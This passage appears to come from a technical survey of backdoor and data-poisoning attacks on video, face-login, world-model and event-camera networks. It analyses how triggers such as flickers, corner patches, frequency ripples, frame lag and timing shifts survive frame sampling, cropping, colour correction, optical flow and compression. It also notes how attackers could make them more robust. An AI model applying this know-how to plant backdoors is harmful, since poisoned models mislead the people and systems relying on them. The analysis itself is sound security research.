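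Other triggers can depend on the relation between frames. Hammoud and colleagues suggest video lag as a trigger that looks natural. If the picture freezes for ten frames, a stride of 2 still yields five identical frames in a row. Sixteen evenly spaced frames include at most one from the freeze, and that frame alone can't show that the picture had stopped.

### Averaging frames instead of dropping them

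Some frame-rate converters blend neighbouring frames instead of discarding them. For a trigger with a period of 2 frames, averaging each pair gives every output frame a factor of $1-D$. This removes the flicker and tints every clip equally, whichever frame comes first, whereas dropping frames leaves half of the clips unchanged.

For other periods, averaging weakens the flicker before any aliasing takes place. If the scene barely moves, averaging groups of $s$ frames multiplies the strength of the flicker by

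$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi s/T)}{s\,\sin(\pi/T)}\right|$$

A flicker with the invented period of 2.8 frames keeps 43% of its strength when the pipeline averages pairs of frames, and 8% when it averages groups of three. A flicker with a period of 24 frames keeps 99% and 98%. Dropping frames usually preserves a fast flicker's full strength but changes its apparent speed. Averaging therefore weakens fast flickers more than dropping frames does, but has almost no effect on slow ones.

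If the software averaged each sixteenth of the 300-frame video into one picture, a square on ten frames would always leave some trace, but it would be at most 53% opaque. Sampling evenly spaced frames instead captures the square at full opacity 53% of the time and misses it otherwise.

A camera that films a screen both averages the light during each exposure and misses whatever is shown between exposures. The two formulas therefore give only a rough idea of what would reach the model in the login system that Guo and colleagues describe.

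### Ripples across the picture and over time

Li and colleagues build their trigger in four steps. They first apply the Fourier transform mentioned earlier, which expresses the video as a sum of ripples, each with its own direction across the picture and its own speed. They then add a fixed amount to a chosen set of ripples and transform the result back into frames. This can produce pixel values outside the range from 0 to 255, so the last step forces them back into it. The changes are faint, with a reported image-quality score of about 42 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about two brightness levels out of 255.

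A ripple with time number $k$ goes through $k$ cycles over the $N$ frames of the video. Its value at frame $n$ follows $e^{2\pi i k n/N}$, which is a compact way of writing a wave. If the sampler keeps every $s$-th frame, and $s$ divides $N$, then sampled frame $m$ is original frame $sm$, and the wave becomes

$$e^{2\pi i k (sm)/N} = e^{2\pi i k m/(N/s)}$$

Sampling with a stride of $s$ leaves $N/s$ frames. Adding $N/s$ to $k$ adds one whole cycle between sampled frames, which leaves their values unchanged, so ripple $k$ becomes ripple $k \bmod (N/s)$, the remainder when $k$ is divided by $N/s$. In a 64-frame video with a stride of 2, ripple 40 becomes ripple 8 of the 32-frame clip, and ripple 32 becomes ripple 0, which is the same in every frame.

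This is the same aliasing that affects the blue flicker, with one difference that favours the attacker. The flicker is uniform across the picture, so only a tint remains once it stops, whereas a ripple that stops moving still leaves its pattern in the sampled frames. A model could learn that pattern, its movement, or both. This may be one reason the attack still worked when Li and colleagues reduced their videos from 32 frames to 16, although that test does not show which of these the model learned.

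In Li and colleagues' main settings, the trigger is also concentrated near the start and end of the video, although they describe it as distributed across the whole video. They add the same amount to ten neighbouring temporal frequencies, and waves with neighbouring frequencies and equal strength reinforce each other at one moment and largely cancel at others. With a standard Fourier transform, about 90% of the added energy falls in the first and last tenths of the video, whichever ten neighbouring frequencies they choose. This doesn't weaken the attack in their experiments, because they add the trigger to frames that the sampler has already picked. If a supplier put the same trigger into a 300-frame file, a short run of frames from the middle would contain little of it.

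The unexplained mismatch between the published trigger's time numbers and the 32-frame videos makes it impossible to predict how a given stride affects the trigger. Li and colleagues' AAAI conference version repeats the numbers, and one experiment in the appendix of the longer version even uses numbers that start at 90. The printed formula for the transform also lacks a factor of 2π, so the text alone doesn't show what the software did.

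### A surviving trigger that the model does not learn

All of these figures describe what reaches the model, but the model may not learn to use it. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, every frame of the flicker arrived intact. When they altered up to 40% of the live videos, chosen at random, the attack success rate (ASR) of their main network stayed below 7%. When they instead altered the same share of videos but chose the hardest to recognise, the ASR rose to about 75% or more. The trigger and the sampling were the same in both cases. The altered videos were correctly labelled, so the network could learn to classify most of the randomly chosen ones without relying on the flicker.

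Unpoisoned models also miss evidence in the frames they receive. Zhao, Fu and colleagues' sampler caught 84.7% of the inserted pictures, but the model given those frames identified the insert in only 65.3% of multiple-choice questions. In *The Low Frequency Trap*, supplying four frames per second instead of one raised the share of correct counts for a bouncing ball from 19.6% to 29.3%, but the times Gemini gave for the bounces hardly ever matched the real ones. A backdoored model has the advantage of training on its trigger, so the comparison is only a loose one.

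## Experiments with missing frames and changed timing

The calculations so far estimate how much of a trigger reaches the model, but only experiments can show whether the model reacts to it. Some of the experiments below vary the number of triggered frames in a clip, one drops half of the frames, and several change the trigger itself after training. None of them tests an unknown pipeline in which the sampler also changes between training and use. They are only indirect evidence about models that answer questions about videos, because they involve action classifiers, face login systems, a model that predicts traffic, and networks for an unusual kind of camera.

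### Triggers on every frame, and a picture that freezes

In known-pipeline tests, Hammoud and colleagues altered all 32 frames of each clip with one of five triggers. These were the patch, a faint blended image, overlaid light and dark bands, a slight warp, and a change to one component of the picture's fine detail. On UCF-101 with an I3D network, fixed triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.26% to 99.97%, and versions that changed from frame to frame reached 99.34% to 100%. The lowest ASR for a fixed trigger across their three datasets was 86.73%, for the blended image on HMDB-51.

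Frame lag is a more demanding case because it exists only in the relation between frames. With a lag of two frames, Hammoud and colleagues measured an ASR of 97.20% on UCF-101. With a lag of three frames, the ASR was 98.76% on HMDB-51 and 98.19% on Kinetics-Sounds, a subset of Kinetics whose actions also have recognisable sounds. Clean accuracy on UCF-101 fell from 93.95% to 92.94%, a larger drop than any of their other visual triggers caused on that network. The lag also worked on two other networks, with an ASR of 99.97% on SlowFast and 97.96% on TSM.

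MMAction2 normally feeds TSM one random frame from each segment of the video, and Hammoud and colleagues kept the toolkit's default settings apart from the learning rate and the length of training. Frames from different segments are rarely neighbours, so a two-frame lag in the stored video would almost never be detectable in the sampled frames. The ASR of nearly 98% on TSM is hard to explain unless the lag was applied to frames that the sampler had already picked, so the frame-lag results are probably known-pipeline results too.

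A lag in the stored file would be much more fragile. If frames 101 to 103 are identical, a stride of 2 picks either 101 and 103, which preserves the freeze, or only 102, which removes it. A freeze is guaranteed to put two identical frames in the sample only if it lasts at least twice the stride. At a stride of 8, that is 16 frames, or about half a second at 30 frames per second, which a viewer might notice.

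### How many triggered frames a model needs

In their supplement, Hammoud and colleagues put the trigger in fewer frames of each 32-frame clip, using the same number in training and testing. The table shows the ASR on UCF-101 for fixed triggers. The result for all 32 frames comes from the main experiments.

| Trigger | 1 frame | 8 frames | 16 frames | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.62% | 99.58% | 99.68% | 99.63% |
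| Light and dark bands | 95.27% | 99.58% | 99.95% | 99.97% |
| Warped picture | 69.84% | 94.90% | 98.36% | 99.84% |
| Blended image | 65.15% | 96.25% | 98.57% | 99.26% |
| Fine detail | 3.52% | 3.75% | 95.00% | 99.34% |

A conspicuous trigger on one frame in 32 is enough for a strong backdoor, but a faint one needs more frames. The differences are larger on Kinetics-Sounds, where the patch reached 83.03% and warping 17.81% with one frame, while the fine-detail trigger reached only 5.95% even with 16.

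The rates near 4% probably mean that the model learned no backdoor. If a model can't detect the trigger, a tenth of its training videos carry the target label for no visible reason, so it will predict that class slightly too often. The one-frame models also had lower clean accuracy, between 92.18% and 93.23%, against 93.95% for a clean model, as expected if some of the poisoned videos acted as labelling errors.

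The jump in the last row looks like a threshold between 8 and 16 frames, but its position is uncertain. When the fine-detail trigger changed from frame to frame, eight frames were enough for 96.33%. Hammoud and colleagues give one figure per setting, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from chance variation between training runs.

These figures all assume that the clip includes the triggered frame. If the trigger is on one frame near the middle of a stored 300-frame video, a random clip of 32 frames with a stride of 2 includes that frame about 13% of the time. Even if the model had learned the patch as well as it did in this experiment, a system that samples one random clip per video would respond to about 12% of triggered videos (0.13 × 0.93), not 93%. The model would probably learn the patch less well, because sampling would also miss the trigger during training and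 reduce a 10% poisoning rate to an effective 1.3%.

### Why training on one triggered frame worked best

An attacker who trains the model can choose how many triggered frames each training clip contains, but the finished system may give the model a different number. To test this, Hammoud and colleagues trained separate models on clips with 1, 8, 16 or 32 triggered frames, and another on clips where the number varied at random. They tested every model on each of the four fixed numbers. The model trained on a single triggered frame gave the best results across these tests.

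A simplified model can explain this. It adds up evidence from 32 frames and outputs "archery" when the total passes 10 points. If every training clip has 32 yellow squares, half a point per square is enough, because the total is 16. A clip with one square then scores only half a point, too little to produce "archery". If each training clip has only one square, the model has to learn to give that square more than 10 points, and any further squares only add to the total. Real networks are more complicated, but I3D does average its features over time before classifying a clip.

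This fits the explanation in the supplement, where Hammoud and colleagues attribute the rising ASRs in the table mostly to the number of triggered frames at test time rather than in training. A model trained on the hardest case has an easier task when more of the trigger is present at test time.

The advantage cannot hold for every trigger. With one fine-detail frame per clip, the model learned no useful backdoor that could generalise. Neither the text nor the caption names the trigger used in the full grid, and the result is for UCF-101 only. The arithmetic also doesn't apply to a lag or a flicker, since a single frame cannot contain either.

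This finding is less useful to a data supplier than to a contractor. Random frame sampling varies the number of triggered frames in each training clip, sometimes leaving none. The closest match in the grid is therefore the model trained on varying numbers of triggered frames, which did not do as well as the single-frame model. The grid also does not test a changed stride.

### Dropping half of the frames

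Li and colleagues came closest to testing an unknown pipeline. In the test mentioned earlier, they cut triggered 32-frame videos to 16 frames, using UCF-101 and S3D, another 3D convolutional network. The ASR was 96.36% and clean accuracy was 90.98%. In the known-pipeline test, where S3D received all 32 frames, the ASR was 96.9% and clean accuracy was 90.3%. The ASRs differ by about half a percentage point, which could easily be chance variation between training runs.

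In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied how many of the trigger's spatial components they altered. Res(2+1)D and SlowFast reached an ASR of around 80% when they altered 1.2% of the components, whereas S3D did not learn the backdoor until they altered about 14%. Because S3D was harder to backdoor than the other two networks, the 16-frame result is unlikely to have come from picking the most susceptible one.

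The result covers only one network, one dataset and one ratio. The test skipped the reduction to 32 frames, the step where a sampler usually discards the most frames. The poisoning rate was also high, at 20%, so the attack could succeed even if some triggers reached the network damaged.

Li and colleagues do not say which 16 frames they kept, and for this trigger the choice could matter more than the number. Most of the added energy lies near the start and end of the video, as the previous section explained. Under a standard Fourier transform over 32 frames, taking every second frame keeps exactly half of the added energy, so the trigger is as strong per frame as in the full video. The middle 16 frames contain only about 3% of the added energy. A test that kept a short run of frames from the middle would have been much harder for the attacker, and the usual samplers for 3D networks produce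 short runs.

### Frequencies the model never trained on

Li and colleagues also tested models trained with waves 35 to 44 on the time axis by adding other blocks of ten neighbouring waves at test time. They left the models and the spatial part of the trigger unchanged. Lower frequencies activated the backdoor in all four networks, but the ASR gradually declined as the frequencies rose. SlowFast's rate dropped quickly once the block started above 50, while Res(2+1)D's stayed high.

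They call this effect collateral damage and attribute it to the last step in making the trigger, which forces pixel values back into the permitted range. If the added wave would raise a bright pixel to 270, for example, the software cuts the value to 255. This flattens the top of the wave, which adds other frequencies to the original one. The training videos therefore contained traces of many frequencies, and the model may have learned to associate those traces with the target class.

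The formula for the trigger suggests another explanation, which Li and colleagues do not discuss. All waves in a Fourier transform have the same value at the first frame, frame 0. For a block of ten waves that starts at any number $k_0$,

$$\sum_{k=k_0}^{k_0+9} e^{2\pi i k n/N} = 10 \quad \text{at } n = 0$$

Changing the block therefore leaves the first frame of the triggered video unchanged. With 32 frames, that frame carries about 31% of the added energy. A model that had learned to recognise the pattern in the first frame would respond to every block. But SlowFast responded less to high frequencies, so it must also have used later frames. Altering only the first frame at test time would show how much of the effect that frame accounts for.

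The two explanations lead to different predictions about frame sampling. If the model has learned traces of many frequencies, it should still respond fairly well to the trigger at a new stride, because skipping frames also shifts the trigger's frequency. If it relies on the first frame, a sampler that starts later in the video would remove most of the signal it uses. Li and colleagues changed the frequency directly and kept the sampling fixed, so their result doesn't favour either prediction.

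### A stronger flicker with the same period

Guo and colleagues trained face login systems on a blue flicker with a strength of 0.07 and activated the backdoor with strengths up to 0.3. A blue value of 200 alternates with 172 at a strength of 0.07 and with 80 at 0.3, which is well above the level of about 0.1 where they say viewers begin to notice the flicker. The table gives the ASR after they poisoned 30% of the live class. "Hardest" means they poisoned the videos that were hardest for their substitute model to recognise as live.

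| Network and choice of videos | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main network, random | 2.2% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| Main network, hardest | 52.4% | 64.5% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| I3D, random | 14.4% | 31.1% | 79.0% | 91.6% |
| I3D, hardest | 92.1% | 98.2% | 100.0% | 100% |

A stronger flicker raises the ASR only if the model has learned the backdoor. When the poisoned videos were chosen at random, the main network, which passes image features to a recurrent network, did not respond to the flicker at any strength tested. On a second dataset of live faces and recordings, however, the ASR rose even with random selection, from 17.3% at a strength of 0.07 to 59.7% at 0.3. When the hardest videos were poisoned instead, it rose from 40.5% to 87.5%.

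The third row is harder to interpret. The increase from 14.4% to 91.6% could mean that I3D had learned a weak backdoor that needed a stronger signal. It could also mean that removing much of the blue from every second frame makes I3D classify a recording as live, with or without a backdoor. Deciding between these explanations would require testing a clean I3D model on the strong flicker, which Guo and colleagues do not report doing.

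In their earlier work with a brightness wave, Bhalerao and colleagues did run this control. At high strengths, even their clean model accepted some triggered recordings as live, and they attributed this to distortion of the picture. Part of the ASR measured for strong triggers can therefore come from distortion that would confuse any model. Guo and colleagues' main network seems less affected, since it accepted only 5.4% of recordings with the strongest flicker when a random 10% of the live videos were poisoned.

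In all of these tests, Guo and colleagues kept the flicker's period at two frames. They illustrate a period of eight frames only to compare how visible it is, so they report no attack success rate for a camera or sampler that changes the flicker's speed.

### A brightness wave in the whole video

Bhalerao and colleagues added their wave before frame sampling and varied its frequency from 0.25 to 6 cycles per second. They poisoned 20% of the training recordings and relabelled these as live. The ASR was 100% at 4 cycles per second and above. They conclude that higher frequencies make the trigger more effective, though not in strict proportion.

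Clip length may explain much of this, because the 12-frame clips span only about 0.9 seconds. A wave at 0.25 cycles per second completes less than a quarter of a cycle in that time, so a clip may get brighter, get darker or hardly change, depending on where it starts. The model has to learn all of these as the same trigger. At 4 cycles per second, each clip contains more than three full cycles and looks much the same wherever it starts. Longer clips should therefore make slow waves more effective, but Bhalerao and colleagues did not vary the clip length.

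The ASR of 100% at 6 cycles per second, the fastest wave they tested, is odd. As the previous section showed, clips of odd-numbered frames would flicker at this frequency, but clips of even-numbered frames would only be uniformly darker, by 20% at the strength they used. Both kinds of clip must have worked, unless the software always started on an odd-numbered frame. The model may have learned to accept darker pictures as live, in which case the trigger no longer depended on time.

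When Bhalerao and colleagues left the labels correct, raising the frequency above 1 cycle per second no longer improved the attack. To get an ASR of just over 50%, they had to poison half of the live videos and strengthen the wave at test time from 0.05 to 0.15. With changed labels, poisoning 3% was enough for a working attack.

Each of these tests appears to use the same frequency in training and testing. They show which frequencies a model can learn when the sampler drops every other frame, but not whether a model that has learned one frequency would respond to another. The model would receive a different frequency if the login system's owner changed the stride after training.

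### A trigger in only some of the frames

The trigger in *BadDreamer* is a delivery rider in yellow approaching the car. The world model receives four frames of a street and predicts the next four. In the poisoned training sequences, the rider is visible in the first four frames and missing from the rest, so the model learns to leave such riders out of its predictions. An attack counts as successful when the rider is absent from all four predicted frames.

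The main test uses scenes where the rider appears in all four input frames. A looser test also includes scenes where the rider appears in only some of them.

| Model | Rider in all four frames | Looser test |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 18.8% | 11.3% |
| 2.5% of training sequences poisoned | 86.2% | 77.6% |
| 5% of training sequences poisoned | 92.5% | 78.4% |

*BadDreamer* attributes the lower rates in the looser test to a backdoor that responds best to a persistent trigger. The clean model also loses the rider more often in the main test, so the raw figures are not quite comparable. The 5% backdoor succeeds in about 91% of scenes in the main test and 76% in the looser one, after excluding the share in which a clean model would have lost the rider anyway. For this backdoored model, the clean model's errors therefore don't account for the gap.

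The looser test mixes different degrees of exposure, so it can't provide a separate rate for two frames or for one. If it includes scenes with all four triggered frames, the rate for partial exposure alone must be below 78.4%. *BadDreamer* also directly compares four triggered frames with two, where the rider appears only in the last two input frames. It shows pictures from four scenes but gives no success rates for this comparison.

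The number of test scenes is also unclear. An appendix lists 28 triggered validation sequences for the 5% setting, but no whole number out of 28 gives 92.5%. If the true number is around that size, a different result on one or two scenes would shift the rates by several percentage points.

Partial exposure reduced the attack's effect on driving more than its effect on the prediction. A second model plans the car's path from the world model's prediction, and *BadDreamer* counts a complete failure when the rider vanishes from the prediction and the planner also fails to slow down or yield. With 5% poisoning, this happened in 86.2% of scenes in the main test and 64.8% in the looser one, a drop of about 21 percentage points, compared with 14 for the prediction alone.

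Frame sampling is less likely to disrupt this kind of trigger than a square on ten frames. A real rider stays in view for a while, so a pipeline that skipped every other frame would still collect four frames with the rider in them. The rider would be missing from some of the collected frames mainly when the rider has just come into view. However, a longer interval between frames would make the rider seem to approach faster, and *BadDreamer* does not test a changed frame rate.

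### Triggers made only of timing

An event camera records a list of events rather than frames. Each event shows which pixel changed in brightness, when it changed, and whether it got brighter or darker. Researchers usually pair these cameras with a spiking neural network, whose units accumulate incoming signals and fire when the total passes a threshold. Before training, software sorts the events into equal time slots, which serve as the sampled frames.

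In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) built triggers that change only the timing of events. Summing a triggered recording over time gives exactly the same image as the original, so a pipeline that did this would remove the trigger completely. They divided each recording into 16 slots and tried three changes: squeezing all the events into one slot, moving them into the first four slots, and shifting the whole recording by eight slots, with the end wrapping round to the start. All poisoned recordings kept their correct labels. The table shows the average ASR for a convolutional spiking network over three training runs.

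| Change in timing | Handwritten digits | Hand gestures | Pictures of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events in one slot | 100% | 84% | 78% |
| Events in the first four slots | 69% | 73% | 100% |
| Whole recording shifted | 22% | 2% | 5% |

The attack sometimes needed few examples. On the digits, 59 squeezed recordings gave an ASR of 100%. On the pictures of objects, nine gave 84%, though with wide variation between runs. A clean network assigned at most about 1% of the altered digits to the target class, so the change in timing alone did not cause the misclassification.

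The poor results for the shift suggest that the network's output depended little on when something happened within the recording. Riaño and colleagues point out that the shift preserves the intervals between most events, and that their network combines evidence from all 16 slots. If classifiers for ordinary video behave the same way, a trigger's position in the clip should matter little, and a random starting frame would weaken the attack less than a new stride, which changes the intervals.

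Position did matter for the squeezed recordings, however. On the gestures, the ASR was 82% when the burst came in the first slot, 80% in the last and 18% in the middle. The sweep does not test whether a model trained with the burst in one slot responds to a burst in another.

The attacker in this study knows how the victim divides time, and all the experiments use 16 slots. Using fewer slots would probably not remove the squeezed trigger unless very few were left. With four slots, one would still hold all the events, whereas a recording with evenly spread events would have a quarter in each. Finer timing patterns would disappear sooner.

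In *T-Backdoor*, Miah, Vu and Bi (2026) varied the number of slots. They changed the labels of their poisoned recordings and used triggers that alter the playback speed, delay the recording or swap slots. Only swapping leaves the sum over time exactly unchanged, because a change of speed or a delay repeats some slots and drops others. With ten slots and 10% of the training data poisoned, nearly all settings gave an attack success rate (ASR) close to 100%. The lowest rates for the speed trigger, between 96.00% and 97.57%, came from playing recordings 1.2 times as fast, the setting closest to normal speed.

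Miah and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5 and 20 slots. The ASR stayed high except for a one-slot delay on the pictures of objects, where it fell to 76% with 20 slots. With 20 slots, a one-slot delay lasts a twentieth of the recording, half as long as with ten. The real duration of this event-camera trigger therefore depends on the pipeline, as it does for a trigger defined in sampled frames. The paper presents the numbers of slots as different settings for the attack, and does not describe training a model with one number of slots and testing it with another.

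Another of their experiments suggests that such a mismatch could matter. They trained networks to link different versions of one trigger to different target classes. With five lengths of delay and five targets, the networks distinguished the delays reliably, with an average ASR above 99% on all three datasets. Five playback speeds were harder to distinguish, with an average ASR of 66% on the pictures of objects. A network that can learn such fine distinctions may not respond to a trigger with the wrong delay, although training on a single delay does not require a network to make these distinctions.

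Unlike a patch, a speed trigger might be activated by recordings that nobody has tampered with if the owner of a backdoored system starts using software that stretches short recordings by repeating their slots. At half speed, the network receives the first five slots of the recording twice each and never receives the rest. Stretching a recording of half the length would produce the same kind of sequence. An accuracy test at the new settings could reveal the problem, because an unusual number of ordinary recordings would be assigned to the target class, but a test at the original settings would not.

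## Cropping, colour changes, optical flow and compression

A trigger that survives frame sampling can still disappear when the pipeline alters the frames. Whether it survives these changes depends more on its position, size and reliance on fine detail than on its timing.

### Cropping and resizing

In the SlowFast pipeline described earlier, the yellow square is about 13 pixels wide when preprocessing cuts a random rectangle out of the resized picture. If the square sits exactly in the bottom right corner and the rectangle's proportions vary between 3:4 and 4:3, a common setting, only about 2% of rectangles include any of the square, while about 70% contain the centre of the picture. The figure for the corner is so low because the rectangle has to reach both the last few columns and the last few rows.

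For the company with the ten sports, only about one of the 50 poisoned videos would show the square in any one epoch, even if the square is on every frame, so the effective poisoning rate drops from 5% to about 0.1%. Cropping at test time usually removes the square less often. Three test crops of a wide picture normally cover its left, middle and right, so one view in three contains the corner. A single central crop never contains it.

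A change in the brightness of the whole frame has no position to lose. If the trigger multiplies every pixel of frame $x_j$ by a factor $a_j$, and $R$ is any combination of cropping, mirroring and resizing, then

$$R(a_j x_j) = a_j R(x_j)$$

because $R$ only selects pixels or takes weighted averages of them. The brightness wave that Bhalerao and colleagues use therefore passes through intact, and so does a flicker in the blue component. They checked this by rotating triggered videos by up to 15 degrees, zooming by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2 and slanting the picture slightly, all before the software cropped the face. The attack success rate (ASR) did not change.

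The faint ripples described earlier are an intermediate case. Every crop contains part of them, but enlarging the crop widens them, and a model that has learned ripples of one width may not respond to ripples of another.

*Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* measured how well a solid 40-pixel-wide patch still triggers the backdoor after various kinds of damage. The user marks an object in the video, and the attack succeeds on a frame if the model outlines nothing. The table gives the ASR when the user marks the object with one point and when they supply its full outline in the first frame.

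| Change to the triggered video | One point | Full outline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 42.7% |
| Patch at half size | 76.4% | 36.3% |
| Three quarters of the patch covered | 68.1% | 35.7% |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 82.5% | 41.6% |
| Darker picture | 91.6% | 35.9% |
| Shifted colours | 92.0% | 42.1% |
| Local motion blur | 73.8% | 27.0% |
| JPEG compression at quality 10 | 98.0% | 76.1% |

Halving the patch's width and height lowered the ASR about as much as covering three quarters of it, and both changes leave a quarter of its area. Covering half of the patch had little effect, and the ASR for one point was still 90.7%. These figures apply to an attacker who controls the training. When the researchers trained the model normally on poisoned data, as the victim of a malicious data supplier would, the ASR for one point was only 3.5%, even with an undamaged patch.

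### A clean-label patch under augmentation

Zhao and colleagues tested an attack closer to a data supplier's situation. Their trigger is a 20 by 20 pixel patch in the bottom right corner. They optimise its pixel values until a clean model tends to assign any video with the patch to the target class. They also slightly alter the rest of each poisoned video to make its ordinary content harder to recognise, so that a model trained on these videos relies more on the patch.

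With an I3D network on UCF-101 and 30% of the target class poisoned, the ASR fell from 82.2% to 56.3% when data augmentation was added to training, in the form of random sampling, cropping and rotation of frames. The paper does not give the strength of these changes or a separate result for each, so the drop could come from cropping, skipped frames or both. The crops were probably milder than MMAction2's default, which would have removed a corner patch from nearly every clip.

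Zhao and colleagues reply that an attacker can overcome augmentation by poisoning more videos. They report no experiment with both augmentation and a higher poisoning rate, and their results without augmentation only partly support this claim.

One advantage of the optimised patch is that it needs few poisoned examples. The reported ASR is 68.1% with 0.001% of the whole dataset poisoned. That percentage can't be right, because 0.001% of the roughly 10,000 training videos is a tenth of a video. The intended figure is probably a fraction of 0.001, or about ten videos. The same mistake seems to occur where a patch of 16 by 16 pixels is described as 0.005% of the picture, when it covers 0.5%.

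Poisoning more of the target class does not always make the attack more successful. The attack success rate (ASR) was highest with about 30% of the class poisoned, stayed above 60% with 20% to 70% poisoned, and fell to nearly zero when every video in the class had the patch. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model with too few clean examples of the class learns other features that stand out more than the patch.

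Augmentation could move that peak. If it removes the patch from half of the poisoned clips, poisoning 60% of the class leaves the patch in about 30% of its clips, and the others again serve as nearly clean examples. Poisoning more clips could therefore make up for some triggers lost in training, but it can't help when the pipeline crops the patch out of the video meant to activate the backdoor.

### Colour changes and filming a screen

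Most pipelines normalise colours with fixed constants, which changes every video in the same way and leaves triggers intact. Cameras and editing software make less predictable changes. One is gamma correction, which raises each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to some power $g$. For a trigger that multiplies brightness by $a_j$,

$$(a_j x_j)^g = a_j^g\, x_j^g$$

The wave is still the same for every pixel in the frame, but its depth changes. At a strength of 0.1, the wave used by Bhalerao and colleagues varies brightness between 80% and 100% of the original. Cubing the values widens this range to 51–100%, while taking the cube root narrows it to 93–100%.

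Bhalerao and colleagues applied random gamma corrections with exponents between 1/3 and 3, which lowered the ASR only slightly. White-balancing each frame separately raised it slightly. They explain that white balance stretched the contrast of the wave along with that of the rest of the picture.

Other white-balance methods could have a different effect. One common method scales red, green and blue until their averages match. A brightness wave lowers all three averages together, so this method would not change it. The blue flicker that Guo and colleagues use lowers only the blue average. If the three averages start equal, the method turns a 14% dip in blue into a dip of just under 5% in all three colours, which is a weaker and different trigger. A method that brings every frame to the same average brightness would remove the brightness wave.

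A patch is less sensitive to colour changes. In the table above, darkening the picture or shifting its colours changed the ASR for one point by at most half a percentage point.

Bhalerao and colleagues designed their trigger to survive filming from a screen, but they simulated the resulting tilt, zoom and contrast changes instead of filming one. In a real attack, the camera's automatic exposure might brighten the picture whenever the trigger darkened it, and the screen's refresh could interfere with the camera's shutter.

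They argue that the trigger would survive filming by a real camera because earlier research on hidden watermarks in films found that slow changes in average brightness survive display and recapture. Guo and colleagues also cite work that supports this. However, the wave was most effective at four cycles per second or more, which is not slow. The simulations are good evidence that the trigger tolerates changes of angle and contrast, but weaker evidence that it would survive filming.

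### Optical flow

Some action-recognition systems also use optical flow, a map of how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. A two-stream system gives the colour frames to one network and the flow to another, then combines their outputs. Flow records movement rather than appearance, so a yellow square that stays in its corner has zero flow, like a still background.

Zhao and colleagues added their optimised patch to the colour frames, calculated optical flow from the altered frames and averaged the two networks' outputs. They did this in a separate experiment on UCF-101 and poisoned 70% of the target class, so the figures are not comparable with the 82.2% above.

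| Input | ASR |
|---|---|
| Colour frames | 68.5% |
| Optical flow | 15.2% |
| Both | 54.7% |

They attribute the drop to the difference between the two kinds of input. The optimisation adjusts colours until a colour network responds to them, and this pattern does not carry over into the flow. The patch changes from frame to frame, and the flow algorithm treats these changes as movement, probably producing an irregular area of false motion. The flow network must have used some of this motion, since 15.2% is well above the roughly 1% that an ordinary patch achieved in their clean-label tests on colour frames.

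The combined result is closer to the colour network's, which can happen when that network is more confident. Suppose the colour network gives archery a probability of 0.9 and swimming 0.05, while the flow network gives archery 0.05 and swimming 0.7. The averages are 0.475 and 0.375, so the system outputs "archery". If the colour network gives archery only 0.6 and swimming 0.3, swimming has the higher average, 0.5 to 0.325. The flow network therefore blocks the attack mainly on videos where the colour network is less certain.

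Optical flow probably does not weaken every trigger this much. A trigger that freezes the video for a few frames reduces the flow to zero across the whole picture, which may be easier to detect than two identical colour frames. A patch that jumps to a new place in every frame would also leave traces in the flow. The effect on a brightness wave is harder to predict, because many flow algorithms assume that a moving object keeps its brightness and may register a change in lighting as motion.

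### What compression discards

Compression usually comes before any of these steps, because the data supplier has to save the video as a file, and a website that hosts the file may compress it again. The compression software, called a codec, divides each picture into small blocks and rewrites each block as a sum of patterns, from coarse to fine. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. With a step of 20, a strength of 200 is stored as 10, and decoding restores it to 200, but a strength of 6 becomes 0.3 and rounds to zero, so that pattern is lost. Fine patterns are usually weak, and many codecs also use larger steps for them, so they tend to be lost first.

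For most frames, a video codec predicts each block by copying a block from another frame, shifted to follow the motion. It stores only the rounded difference between the prediction and the real block. If a faint pattern changes in every frame, the codec has to store each change, and whatever rounds to zero is lost. If the pattern stays still, it may only have to survive rounding once, because later predictions copy it.

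Compression should therefore do the most damage to faint, finely detailed triggers, especially those that change from frame to frame. Hammoud and colleagues tested one such trigger, blended noise that is different in every frame. A plain square should survive because it contains mostly coarse patterns, and a frozen picture should survive because repeated frames leave almost nothing to store.

A brightness wave mainly changes the coarsest pattern in each block, so it should survive moderate compression. Codecs usually store colour at a lower resolution than brightness. This removes fine colour detail, but the blue flicker has none to lose because it is uniform across the frame.

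### Compression tests on still images

In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) compressed both poisoned and clean images before training. The table shows the ASR of three faint triggers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. All three normally work well without compression.

| Compression | Fine detail | Warped picture | Reduced colour levels |
|---|---|---|---|
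| JPEG 2000 | 12.35% | 75.09% | 48.27% |
| BPG | 13.07% | 76.97% | 44.97% |
| A neural-network codec | 12.53% | 77.58% | 44.17% |

The fine-detail trigger barely works after compression. Its ASR is only 12% or 13%, and about ten points of that could be ordinary correct answers if the tests include images that already belong to the target class. Warping survives compression better, probably because it moves parts of the picture instead of adding detail, but its advantage depends on the network. With the neural codec, warping's ASR was 77.58% on one image network and 16.74% on another. On a set of traffic signs, two clean-label attacks had ASRs of only 10.04% and 17.27% after compression.

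Hammoud and colleagues extended these same types of fine-detail and warping triggers to video, with ASRs above 99% on UCF-101, but their tests did not compress the videos after adding the triggers. The image results suggest that compressing a video for storage could remove much of the fine-detail trigger before training begins.

BPG is the most relevant of the three methods because it uses the still-picture part of HEVC, a widely used video codec. It is a reasonable guide to what happens to key frames, but it doesn't use prediction between frames, so it can't be used to judge how well a trigger survives in frames that a codec reconstructs from their neighbours.

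An attacker who expects compression can train a backdoor to survive it. *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that common image backdoors are vulnerable to compression, but that backdoors trained to resist it withstood several compression methods, including some not used in training. The attacker must control the training, as a dishonest contractor would.

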